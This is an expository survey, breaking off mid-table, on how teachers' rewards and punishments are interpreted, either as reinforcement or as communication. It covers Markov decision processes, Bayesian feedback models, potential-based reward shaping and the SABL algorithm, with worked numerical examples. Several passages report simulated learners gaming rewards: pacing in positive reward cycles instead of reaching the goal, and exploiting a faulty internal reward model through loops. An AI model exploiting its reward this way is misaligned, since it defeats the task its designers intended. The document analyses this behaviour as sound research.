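# Normative models of teaching and learning with evaluative feedback

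## The learning problem and the terms it needs

Evaluative feedback is the reward, punishment or deliberate silence that a teacher gives in response to a learner's action. The teacher does not show or name the right action. Parents praise and scold children, owners train dogs with biscuits, and in recent decades people have tried to train robots and software in a similar way. Normative models of this exchange specify how the teacher should choose signals, given how the learner will interpret them, and how the learner should interpret them, given how the teacher chose them. The problem is difficult mostly because each answer depends on the other.

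*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of Fido, a dog whose owner wants him to walk to the house along a path and keep out of the flowerbeds. In the experimental version, the yard is a grid of nine tiles. Fido starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. The path runs up the left edge, then along the top, and the other four tiles are flowerbeds. After each step, the owner can give him treats, praise him, do nothing, scold him or give him a mild shock.

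Suppose Fido takes one step up the path to the house and his owner gives him a biscuit. On the reinforcement reading, feedback is a quantity to maximize, so Fido learns that this step earns a biscuit. On the communicative reading, feedback is evidence about what the teacher wants or knows, so Fido learns that his owner wants him to go this way. For a single step, both readings send Fido up the path, but they can lead to different behavior over a whole walk. If the owner gives a biscuit for every step toward the house, meaning only "yes, that way", a dog that maximizes biscuits has a reason to walk back and forth along the path and never go in. Such a loop is called a positive reward cycle.

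Parents face the same ambiguity. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) imagine a toddler, Eve, whose parents give her a sticker for using the toilet. They may think that Eve loves stickers and will want another. Or they may think that Eve knows stickers are given for a reason and will infer that the toilet is the right place to go. Eve has to guess which kind of parents she has, and they have to guess which kind of child she is only from what she does next.

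### States, actions, rewards and values

The vocabulary for Fido's half of the problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a learner can find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Its basic model is the Markov decision process, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build from five parts:

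- a set of states $s$ (here, the tile Fido stands on);
- a set of actions $a$ (a step up, down, left or right);
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $r(s,a)$, a number the learner receives at once for taking $a$ in $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step the learner has to wait for it.

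"Markov" refers to the assumption in the third item that where Fido lands depends on his current tile and the step he takes, not on how he got there. A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions, so $\pi(s)$ is the action the learner takes in state $s$.

Reward is immediate. Value is the total that the learner can expect to collect from here on, with later rewards discounted. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and acting as well as possible afterwards, is

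$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for that first action, $r_1$ the reward one step later, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over whatever chance is involved.

Numbers help here. Let the owner give a reward of 1 for the step into the house, −1 for every step onto a garden tile and nothing otherwise, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. The last step of the walk is worth 1. The step before it earns nothing itself but leads to a 1 one step later, so it is worth 0.9. The step before that is worth 0.81, and the first step, from the starting tile, 0.729. If Fido instead steps right from the start, into the flowers, he loses 1 at once. His best move from there is to step back and take the path after all, so the total comes to −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.729, or about −0.41. He goes up the path. (Without the punishments the route through the garden would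 also be worth 0.729, since it too is four steps long, and a reward at the house alone would give Fido no reason to spare the flowers.)

Each of those numbers came from the one that follows it on the walk. The general form of that dependence is the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

As long as $\gamma$ is below 1, only one table of values satisfies this equation for a given set of rewards. Chi and colleagues explain that one can find it by starting from any table, recomputing every entry from the right-hand side, and repeating. Each pass multiplies the largest error by $\gamma$ or less, so when $\gamma$ is 0.9, 22 passes are enough to cut that error to under a tenth of its starting size.

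The Bellman equation requires values to be consistent with one another but doesn't constrain rewards in this way, and much of the theory of evaluative feedback depends on this difference. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a jar of honey. If the only reason to open the jar is to reach in, then the value of opening it comes entirely from the value of reaching in. Someone who placed a high value on opening the jar and none on reaching in would be incoherent. But there is no contradiction in rewards that differ from one moment to the next, as when a lactose-intolerant person enjoys mint-chip ice cream and then feels sick.

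What a learner can infer from a teacher's signal depends on whether it stands for a reward or a value. In another of their examples, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair from which he could reach a shiny object on the counter, which she knows is a butcher's knife. If her scolding means that climbing onto the chair has low value, the toddler can conclude that the counter and the shiny object are bad too, though he has tried neither, because the chair would not have low value if it led to something wonderful (unless the climb itself was the problem). If the scolding is only an unpleasant event attached to the chair, he can conclude nothing from it about the counter.

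### Signals as evidence

The communicative reading needs a second tool, a rule for revising a guess when new evidence arrives. That is Bayes' rule, which Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, put at the centre of their model of teaching. For a hypothesis and a signal it reads:

$$P(\text{hypothesis} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{hypothesis})\, P(\text{hypothesis})}{\sum P(\text{signal} \mid \text{each hypothesis})\, P(\text{each hypothesis})}$$

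$P(\text{hypothesis})$ is the prior, the probability the learner assigns to the hypothesis before seeing the signal. $P(\text{signal} \mid \text{hypothesis})$ is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that signal if the hypothesis is true. The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis the learner is considering.

Suppose Fido is on the middle tile, where four steps are possible, and has no idea which one the owner wants. Each step then has a 0.25 probability of being right. He tries one, and the owner praises him. This owner praises right steps 90% of the time and wrong steps, through inattention or kindness, 10% of the time. The probability that a step is right and gets praised is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and the probability that it is wrong but gets praised anyway is 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. Given the praise, the probability that Fido's step was right is therefore 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075)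 = 0.75. If he repeats the step and gets praised again, and the owner's slips are independent, it rises to about 0.96. The learner's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible targets at a given moment.

The same praise would be weaker evidence from an owner who praises wrong steps half the time, and would raise Fido's 0.25 only to 0.375. If she praised all steps equally often, it would stay at 0.25. The figures of 90% and 10% are a feedback model, which is the learner's assumption about how likely each signal is, given the action taken and the target policy. The learner has to get this model from somewhere, and if the model is wrong, the learner will reach the wrong answer even with correct reasoning. Shafto and colleagues observe that most models of learning had largely left out this part of the calculation and treated examples as if they occurred more or less at random.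 That assumption is implausible when a teacher is choosing the examples.

### Teacher and learner in one notation

Ho and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, put both parties into a single model, a Markov decision process with two players. At each time step $t$ the learner is in state $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$, the teacher replies with feedback $f_t$, and the next state follows. Feedback is a number from −1 to 1. Praise might be 0.5 and an electric shock −1, and silence sits at 0. The rest of the set-up consists of five definitions:

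- The interaction history, $h_t = (s_0, a_0, f_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, f_t)$, is everything that has passed between the two so far.
- The learning strategy $L$ turns a history into a policy $\pi_t$, the one the learner follows next.
- The target policy $\pi^*$ is the rule from situations to actions that the teacher wants the learner to follow. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning use the same symbol for the policy that earns the most reward, which need not be the same thing.)
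- The feedback policy $F_t$ is the teacher's current rule for answering a given action in a given state.
- The teaching strategy $T$ turns a history into a feedback policy.

Teaching strategy and feedback policy are separate terms because one can change while the other stays the same. An owner who starts with biscuits and later only nods has one teaching strategy and a changing series of feedback policies, and the change matters to a learner that maximizes reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* is a survey of methods that add extra reward to speed up learning. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out there that the established guarantees cover extra signals that stay fixed, whereas feedback in current systems shifts during training.

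In this model, a teaching strategy is better the sooner the learner's successive policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ match more of the target. The model leaves out several things that a real owner would worry about. It assumes that moves always succeed, that Fido has no desires of his own, such as rolling in the flowerbed, and that the owner loses nothing by giving biscuits or attention.

The two readings of feedback differ in how the learner uses the number $f_t$. On the reinforcement reading, the learner substitutes $f_t$ for $r$ in the Bellman equation. On the communicative reading, the learner uses $f_t$ as the signal in Bayes' rule, and the hypotheses are all the target policies the teacher might have in mind. Even Fido's small yard has 2,592 such policies, counting every way of assigning one step to each of the eight tiles outside the house.

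The number after the letter shows how far each side takes the other into account. T0, the literal teacher, reports on the action by a fixed rule without considering what the learner will infer. L0, the literal learner, applies Bayes' rule assuming the teacher is T0. T1, the pedagogic teacher, chooses signals based on what L0 will infer from them. L1, the pragmatic learner, applies Bayes' rule assuming the teacher is T1.

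### What "normative" means, and where the models came from

A normative model describes what would work best under stated assumptions, whether or not anybody behaves that way. The word "normative" does not imply moral approval of shocks or scolding. The results depend on the assumptions, so the best feedback would probably change if the aim changed from teaching early to teaching with little effort. The two learners in Ho and colleagues' work are formal models of how two kinds of pupil would respond to a teacher's actions. Ho and colleagues say explicitly that these are not models of the people in their experiments, who acted as teachers.

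People do not have to follow a normative model, so their behaviour does not always count against it. If someone's feedback would teach a reward-maximizing dog the wrong behaviour, she may be a poor teacher or a good teacher with a different sort of pupil in mind, and the model alone cannot settle which. Researchers can, however, use the model to work out what each assumption about the pupil would require of her, then check her behaviour against those requirements in an experiment. Shafto and colleagues add that a rational model helps explain why people act as they do even when they only approximate it, and gives researchers a baseline for studying things like imperfect memory.

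The oldest source of these models is research on animal learning. Edward Thorndike's law of effect (1898) and B. F. Skinner's work on operant conditioning (1938) started from the tendency of animals to repeat what turns out well, and in the 1950s and 1960s psychologists applied the same principles to raising children. Ho and colleagues, in the 2017 paper, count this among several research programmes that disappointed. Developmental psychologists moved on to learning by observation and instruction, biologists found surprisingly few animals that teach each other by reward and punishment, and machines that people trained with rewards often unlearned their early lessons. Another source is philosophy, where Grice (1957) argued in *Meaning* that to mean something is to intend an effect that comes about through the audience's recognizing that intention. Grice could try to get a greedy man out of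 a room by throwing a pound note out of the window, which doesn't depend on the man recognizing the purpose, or by pointing to the door, which does. Bayesian models of teaching formalized a similar idea. In the work of Shafto and colleagues, the teacher picks examples that will raise the learner's belief in the right answer, and the learner draws conclusions knowing that the teacher picked them for that purpose. Those models covered examples but not praise and blame. Ho and colleagues combined these lines of research to model rewards and punishments, and argued that feedback works best as information about the value of an action. Their paper was prompted by a mismatch between human teachers, who use rewards as messages, and machines designed to accumulate rewards. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), a study of how people interpret learning machines, still describes this mismatch.

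### The choices a designer faces

Building a learner that uses human feedback requires answering a series of questions in order, because most of them depend on earlier answers.

1. Is a signal a reward to collect or evidence to interpret?
2. If it is evidence, what feedback model should the learner assume, including what silence means, and how does it get from there to a belief about the target policy?
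3. Should the learner stop at L0, or assume a teacher who has already thought about what L0 will infer?
4. Does the teacher choose each signal for its immediate effect, or plan a whole course of lessons?
5. How much computation can the learner afford? A yard of sixteen tiles instead of nine already allows more than 13 million target policies.
6. Do real teachers and learners behave as the model requires?
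7. Which learner is the safest choice when the actual teacher may not be the one it assumes?

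## Deciding what a reward or punishment means

Before Fido can learn from a biscuit, he has to decide what it means. In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues split this decision into two parts. The first is whether to treat the signal as a reward to collect or as a comment on the value of an action. The second is what changes in the learner afterwards. It may only revise its estimates of which actions lead to the things it wants ("value update"), or it may come to want different things ("reward update").

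A learner on her own has little use for reward update. If the local shop stops selling honey, someone who likes it may stop going there, but she has no reason to stop liking honey. She judges everything else by her rewards, so she has nothing to judge the rewards themselves by, and if she could change them at will, she might end up wanting things that harm her. Reward update is more useful when there are other people to learn from. A child who notices that the healthiest adults around her enjoy avocados would probably do well to acquire the taste. Natural selection could favour creatures that copy the tastes of successful companions, even though no such creature could justify the change by its original tastes.

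### Four kinds of learner

Ho and colleagues imagine a father who rewards his daughter for sharing her toys and punishes her for hoarding them. Together, the two choices give four ways she might learn from his praise.

| | Her wants stay the same | Her wants change |
|---|---|---|
| Praise is a prize | She shares in order to get praise | She shares for the praise until she likes sharing itself |
| Praise is a comment | She concludes that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as lasting friendships | She concludes that her father cares about fairness for its own sake, and comes to care about it too |

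The daughter who shares to get praise is following the simplest form of the reinforcement reading. Behaviourists called this way of teaching shaping. To make a pigeon peck a button, a trainer feeds it for moving toward the button, then for touching it, then for pecking it. A teacher can help a learner this way without sending any message. Suppose a beehive is usually empty but occasionally full of bees. A child relying on her own experience may need many visits to learn how bad the hive is on average. A parent who scolds her mildly every time she approaches helps her reach the right estimate sooner.

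Two other children in the paper read praise as a comment. Maria, a toddler, is struggling to open a box when her mother smiles, encourages her and then has to leave. Maria already wanted to open the box, and she takes the smile to mean that she is making progress, so she keeps trying. Allen's mentor praises short, clear sentences. Allen doesn't care for them at first, but he keeps writing them after he graduates and the mentor stops reading his work, because by then he finds them satisfying. Researchers on child-rearing call a change like Allen's internalization.

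Ho and colleagues give little attention to a learner who treats praise as a reward and whose own wants also change. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built such a learner in *Value Internalization*. While a caregiver is present, it treats her approval as reward and trains a model of what she rewards. After she leaves, the model supplies the rewards instead.

Adopting someone else's wants is risky if the learner can't tell means from ends. In one of Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's tasks, the learner has to move a boulder so that another character can reach a green square. The caregiver gives her reward when that character arrives. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that it might be more natural to praise the learner as soon as it has moved the boulder, since its part is then over. But a learner that simply internalizes whatever earned praise would come to value moving boulders. To avoid this, it would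 have to infer what the caregiver wanted, which their learner doesn't do.

### A corridor where pacing pays

The main argument against the reinforcement reading can be made with just three positions in a row: Start, Middle and Door. The learner begins at Start, and its walk ends when it reaches Door. The teacher wants it to go straight there, so she gives +1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back. The discount factor is 0.9.

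A learner that walks straight to the Door collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A learner that paces between Start and Middle collects 1 on every second step, forever:

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

So a learner that maximizes reward will pace back and forth. The step back earns nothing by itself, but it has a high value because it lets the learner earn the next +1. This is the same problem as with the biscuits on Fido's garden path.

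How hard would the teacher have to punish each step back to stop this? Consider the learner at Middle. Going to the Door pays 1 and ends the walk. Stepping back costs the punishment $p$ and returns it to Start, from where a direct walk is worth 1.9, one step later. It will prefer the Door only if

$$1 \geq -p + 0.9 \times 1.9 = 1.71 - p$$

which means that $p$ must be at least 0.71. She has to punish a fairly harmless step almost three quarters as strongly as she rewards a good one. She could instead reduce the reward for the first step to 0.21 or less, or raise the reward at the Door to 4.74 or more. Any of these will work, but she can't find the right numbers by asking whether each step was correct. She has to work out what the learner could do with the whole pattern of rewards.

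The result also depends on how much the learner values later rewards. In this corridor, pacing beats the direct walk only when the discount factor is above about 0.62. This agrees with a finding Ho and colleagues cite from research on machines with human trainers, where people succeeded only with programs that counted immediate rewards and ignored later ones. A time limit does little to fix the problem, as Ho and colleagues note in the 2019 paper. With six steps available and no discounting, the learner can pace back and forth twice, then go to the Door, and collect 4 instead of 2.

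Now suppose the learner reads +1 as "correct". At Middle it has two possible steps, and it begins by giving each a 0.5 probability of being right. If the teacher is as reliable as Fido's owner, one +1 for stepping to the Door raises that step's probability to 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.99. The learner could go back to Start for more praise, but that praise would only confirm that forward is right at Start and would give it no reason to step back from Middle. Because the learner isn't adding up the signals, no loop of them can be worth more than finishing.

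The phrase "comment on value" can mislead, because a step in the wrong direction can also have a high value. If the house is worth 1 and nothing else matters, the step through the Door has a value of 1, the first step has a value of 0.9, and the step back from Middle has a value of 0.81, because the learner can turn round. A teacher who reported those values would praise the step back almost as much as a step forward. The learner would still end up at the Door if it compared the numbers, but not if it took any praise as approval. The +1 and 0 in the corridor are comparisons between a step and its alternatives, and the argument works best for feedback of that kind.

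### Charging for lost ground

The teacher in the corridor went wrong by paying for progress without charging for its loss. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The teacher gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. For a move from $s$ to $s'$ she pays

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

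on top of whatever rewards the learner already gets. They proved that payments of this form never change which policies are best. They also proved that, apart from a simple rescaling of the rewards, any other scheme may make the learner settle on a worse policy, unless the teacher knows more about the environment.

In the corridor, let the potential be minus the number of steps left, so that Start has −2, Middle −1 and the Door 0. The first step forward gives a reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, the step to the Door gives 1, and the step back gives −0.8. The direct walk totals 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. One lap of pacing totals 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, and an endless series of laps totals 0.38 / 0.19, which is also 2.

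The two totals agree because of how the payments add up. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the learner arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, and after discounting these two amounts cancel. Over $T$ steps only the ends remain:

$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term is zero if the walk ends at the Door and shrinks toward zero if the walk never ends. Every plan therefore earns the same bonus, $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is 2 here. A lap of this corridor does earn some shaping reward, but the learner can't improve its total by looping. Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward.

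These rewards therefore can't give the learner a goal. If the learner values being in the house at 1, walking there directly is worth 2.9 in total and pacing is worth 2, so it goes in. If it places no value on the house, it has no preference between going in and pacing forever. Fido, who has no desires of his own in the model, would need a separate reward for entering the house.

Ho and colleagues accept that potential-based rewards remove the cycles and that a computer program could deliver them. They doubt that a person could, because it would mean watching every action and choosing a consistent response to each in real time. This seems too pessimistic for a corridor, where a teacher can be safe at any discount factor below 1, without knowing the formula, by taking back 1 for every step back. But Fido's yard has 22 possible steps outside the house, some of them sideways, and most of the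 people who trained virtual dogs in the 2019 experiments left at least one profitable loop in place.

Computer experiments confirm the danger of not penalizing retreat, and also show some limits of the theorem. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained simulated agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid to a goal. When the bonus rewarded progress but did not penalize retreat, the agents failed to learn the task in all 20 runs. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells was worth about 2, comparable to reaching the goal.

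They also tried the exact formula on a grid with a line of lava and a single gap. A potential that measured the shortest open route sped up learning compared with no bonus. A potential that measured straight-line distance gave no clear benefit, and early in training it more than doubled the number of deaths in the lava. The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends, so an agent with a negative potential receives a positive bonus when it dies. Halfway along, a step into the lava gave a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step toward the goal gave about 0.12. Over a whole episode the bonus for dying is no larger than the bonus for arriving, so the best policy is still to avoid the lava, but an agent still moving almost at random hasn't learned that yet. On another grid, with walls in place of lava, some agents that could see only a small area got stuck in loops even with the shortest-route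 potential.

Another option is for software to convert the person's natural feedback into potential-based form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues devised such a conversion in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can change the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues proposed a method that gradually removes the extra rewards during training.

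*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) complicates this defence of the reinforcement reading. It compares two learners with the same experiences. One receives potential-based rewards. The other receives none, but begins with $\Phi(s)$ added to its estimate of the value of every action in state $s$. Wiewiora proved that every experience changes both learners' estimates by the same amount, and that they choose alike as long as their choices depend only on differences between estimates. The rewards that are safe for every environment therefore have the same effect as an initial estimate of how good each state is, which is close to what Ho and colleagues mean by a comment on value.

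### When the feedback stops

Ho and colleagues' second argument is that a learner that works for rewards will eventually stop once the rewards end, which psychologists call extinction. If the learner moves its estimate of an action's value a fifth of the way toward each new result, an estimate of 1 drops below 0.1 after 11 unrewarded tries. Similarly, the daughter who shares only for praise would stop sharing some time after her father left the room.

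Rong and Kleiman-Weiner reproduced this in a five-by-five grid with a few obstacles. The caregiver gave the learner a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square, and each move forward carried a penalty of a little under 0.05. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and the learner's performance quickly fell to zero. Its behavior was still correct by its own standards, since moving still carried a penalty and reaching the square no longer earned a reward.

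The learner with an internal model of the caregiver's rewards kept performing as well as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also keep learning. After training with one obstacle, it practised alone with five and did better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. Stopping learning at that point is a much simpler way to prevent extinction, but the learner then can't improve.

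A learner can exploit an internal reward too. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on only a twelfth of the usual data, the learner earned more and more internal reward but reached the square less and less often, because it had found loops that kept earning reward from the faulty model.

The communicative reading avoids extinction only if the learner knows that the teacher has stopped teaching. Ho and colleagues argue that missing feedback is not a signal, so the daughter's opinion of sharing doesn't change when her father gives none, though they add that it will eventually fade if she never finds out what sharing is good for. But suppose Fido is on the middle tile again, after two rounds of praise have raised his belief in a step to 0.96, and his owner goes indoors. Fido doesn't notice and keeps the same feedback model, so he takes each silence as a sign that the step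 was wrong. His belief falls to 0.75 after the first silence, 0.25 after the second, and about 0.04 after the third. He unlearns the step as fast as he learned it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's model avoids this problem by including a marker of whether the caregiver is present, which a robot in a kitchen or a dog in a garden would have to work out for itself.

Children do keep up rewarded behaviour after the rewards end. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards stopped, they still ate more of it than children who had only tasted it repeatedly. In another study, an adult praised or scolded boys aged 8 to 11 for donating their winnings, and the boys still behaved accordingly two weeks later. Home studies found that four- and five-year-olds often followed their mothers' rules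 when alone, while two- and three-year-olds did so much less. They also found that mild, sparse feedback was associated with more lasting results than constant reward and punishment.

These findings count against the theory that children work only for the next reward, but they are weaker evidence that children interpret feedback as a message. The stickers worked as well as the praise, and a child who has eaten enough red pepper may have come to like it. Ho and colleagues call the evidence for their mechanisms circumstantial because researchers had rarely tested those mechanisms with rewards and punishments.

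### From one action to others

A learner can also use a single signal to draw conclusions about later steps of a plan, as the toddler does when he infers from the chair that the shiny knife on the counter is bad. Ho and colleagues argue that association doesn't explain this inference. A defender of the reinforcement reading might point out that chairs, counters and shiny objects tend to occur together, but the refrigerator is always in the kitchen too, and the toddler doesn't conclude that it is bad. He connects the chair to the knife because climbing up is a way to reach the knife.

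That inference requires a lot of prior knowledge. The toddler has to know that the chair leads to the counter and the counter to the object. He has to assume that his mother sees the same route and expects him to follow it. He also has to believe that she objects to where the route ends. If she objects only because the chair has a loose leg, he will draw the wrong conclusion about the counter. Without the first of these, he learns only about the chair, as a reward-maximizing child would.

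Humans seem to acquire the necessary understanding early. In studies that Ho and colleagues review, infants of 9 and 12 months watched a figure take a detour behind a screen, and looked longer, apparently in surprise, when the screen was removed and there was no obstacle. Children of 18 months who saw an adult try and fail to do something then did what the adult had been attempting. But these studies concern watching others act, and don't show that children reason in the same way about a reward such as a biscuit.

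A reward can also give a learner information about actions it didn't take. Suppose a teacher rewards action A out of 26 possible actions. A learner that knows the teacher rewards only the best action can rule out the other 25 without trying them. A learner that maximizes reward can't rule them out, because any of them might bring a larger reward.

What the learner infers from feedback depends almost entirely on what it assumes about the teacher. When praise for one step raised Fido's belief in it to 0.75, his belief in each of the other three fell to about 0.08 because he assumed that exactly one step was right. If he instead assumed that the teacher praises any acceptable step, and that whether one step is acceptable has no bearing on whether another is, his belief in the other three shouldn't change. Some of the virtual-dog trainers did reward almost any step onto the path, including steps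 in the wrong direction. Ho and colleagues mention other rules a teacher might follow, such as rewarding an action in proportion to how close it is to the best one, as in the game where children call out "warmer" and "cooler". Each rule supports a different inference, and the learner benefits only if it assumes the rule the teacher is using.

### Rewards that are not messages

Some rewards that people give one another aren't meant to teach. Ho and colleagues give the example of a boy whose friends can't help laughing when he passes gas. The laughter is pleasant and is a response to something he did, but he would be wrong to take it as their considered view of his conduct. Ho and colleagues propose that learners separate a teacher's communicative signals from their other pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Learners interpret the signals and treat the other experiences as ordinary rewards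 to maximize.

A learner loses information when it can't perfectly separate feedback on its actions from unrelated signals. Suppose Fido's owner responds to his steps only half the time. The other half, she is thinking about something else and has a 50% chance of smiling whatever he does. Overall, she smiles after 70% of right steps and 30% of wrong ones. A smile now raises Fido's probability that a step was right from 0.25 to about 0.44, whereas a smile from an attentive owner would have raised it to 0.75.

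People use cues such as eye contact or saying the listener's name to show that a signal is meant as a message. Many experiments have found that children copy a demonstration more faithfully and explore less on their own when they receive these cues. These experiments tested only demonstrations, and Ho and colleagues suggest only that a similar process may operate for praise and blame.

The communicative reading doesn't remove every difficulty of the reinforcement reading. Ho and colleagues object that a pigeon being shaped can't tell which of its recent movements earned the food, and recall that Skinner's pigeons developed "superstitious" habits as a result. A learner that reads the food as a message still has to work out which movement the message was about. Knowing something of the teacher's aims may help, because a trainer who keeps looking at the button is probably not responding to a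 wing flap. But the learner must get that knowledge from somewhere.

### Why animals seldom teach this way

If evaluative feedback works well only between creatures that can recognize messages, infer others' goals and adopt those goals, it should be rare in species that do these things poorly. Ho and colleagues claim that it is rare in those species and that their theory explains why. Biologists had expected animals to reward and punish one another often, because animals learn readily from rewards in their surroundings.

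The observations they review are weak evidence that animals teach by encouragement or punishment. Biologists have good evidence of a different sort of teaching, in which adults give the young safe opportunities to practise, as when meerkats bring their pups dead or disabled scorpions. Much of the evidence for encouragement or punishment is anecdotal. One observer saw a male baboon eat poisoned fruit and then threaten younger animals that tried to eat it. A study measured whether macaque infants walked more when their mothers encouraged them by puckering their lips, and found a significant difference in only one week out of 12. Hens peck and scratch at the ground when they see their chicks eating food that the hens take to be bad, but they may only be drawing attention to better food. In the closest case, a female cowbird answers some of a male's songs with a stroke of her wing, and he then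 sings those songs more often, but this is a courtship ritual, not a way of passing on a skill.

Two findings compare humans with other animals more directly. Chimpanzees who watch someone else's actions tend to reproduce the result, while children copy the action itself, even when it fails. Many people learn to enjoy chili peppers, largely through the influence of the people around them, but experimenters have found it extremely difficult to get rats to like them.

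All this fits the theory but doesn't test it very severely. Ho and colleagues concede that teaching of this kind may be hard to detect, so it may be less rare than it appears. The corridor example suggests another explanation, which requires no claim about what animal learners can infer. If learners simply maximize reward, the teacher has to plan her rewards and punishments with some care, and few animals may be able to do that. Other researchers have attributed the rarity of punishment among animals to the lack of a language in which to explain it. Ho and colleagues reply that people often understand a punishment without explanation, and that the lack of language may itself be a symptom of a wider difficulty with communicative intent. That may be right, but each of these accounts predicts the same scarcity, so we can't use it to choose between them.

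## Modelling the teacher and inverting the model

The literal learner, L0, needs only Bayes' rule and a model of how the literal teacher, T0, gives feedback. L0's inferences therefore depend heavily on that model, especially on how it treats the absence of feedback.

### The action-signaling learner

Ho and colleagues wrote down a very plain version of L0 for their 2019 experiments and named it the action-signaling learner. It needs two equations. One gives its belief in each target policy after a history of interaction:

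$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the learner still has to divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The other equation picks the action:

$$\pi_L(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{\pi^*:\ \pi^*(s)=a} P(\pi^* \mid h_t)$$

For each available step, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the target policies that recommend it, then takes the step with the largest total. On the middle tile of Fido's yard, each of the four steps starts with 648 of the 2,592 policies recommending it.

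The learner also needs a formula for $P(f \mid s, a, \pi^*)$. Ho and colleagues used an S-shaped curve:

$$P(f \mid \text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-kf}} \qquad P(f \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{kf}}$$

Here $k$ is a positive number that sets how reliable the learner takes the teacher to be. The ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{kf}$. With $k = 2$, praise of 0.5 is 2.7 times as likely after a right step as after a wrong one, and a shock of −1 is 7.4 times as likely after a wrong step as after a right one. On the middle tile, that praise raises Fido's belief that a step is right from 0.25 to 0.48, and the shock lowers it from 0.25 to 0.04.

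Since exponents add, a learner that starts with no preference among policies can keep a running total of the feedback for each step on each tile. Its belief in a step is proportional to $e$ raised to $k$ times that total. Like a learner that maximizes reward, it adds up signals, but the total for one tile never counts toward a step on another, so it still has no incentive to follow positive reward cycles.

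Silence has an $f$ of 0, which makes the ratio 1 and leaves every belief unchanged. Ho and colleagues wanted to tell two broad kinds of teaching apart, and for that the exact curve mattered little. Other shapes gave similar results in their simulations and pilot studies. The curve matters more to a learner whose teacher hardly ever punishes, because that learner learns nothing from its mistakes and has to keep trying until it happens on the right step.

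### When silence is informative

Many dog trainers hand out treats freely and rarely punish, so a missing treat from them is a fairly clear sign that the dog did the wrong thing. Silence from a trainer who only scolds is a sign that the dog is behaving correctly. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) presents an algorithm based on this observation, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL). *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives a longer account.

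SABL's trainer is a T0 with two habits. She first judges whether the action matches her target policy, and gets this wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. If she judged it right, she stays silent with probability $\mu_+$ and otherwise praises. If she judged it wrong, she stays silent with probability $\mu_-$ and otherwise punishes. That gives every signal a probability:

| Signal | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
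|---|---|---|
| Praise | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu_+)$ | $\varepsilon(1-\mu_+)$ |
| Punishment | $\varepsilon(1-\mu_-)$ | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu_-)$ |
| Silence | $(1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-$ | $\varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-$ |

Take four possible actions, each with a probability of 0.25, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.05. Suppose the trainer is silent after 10% of the actions she judges right and 90% of those she judges wrong. (Because of her errors, she is then silent after 14% of the actions that really are right and 86% of those that really are wrong.) Praise has a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 after a right action and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 after a wrong one, so after praise the learner's belief is

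$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.855}{0.25 \times 0.855 + 0.75 \times 0.045} \approx 0.86$$

For silence, the same calculation uses 0.14 and 0.86, and the belief falls to 0.05. If the trainer has the opposite habits, the two figures swap and silence raises the belief to 0.67.

| Trainer's silence after right / wrong actions | Belief after praise | After silence | After punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 90% (reward-focused) | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
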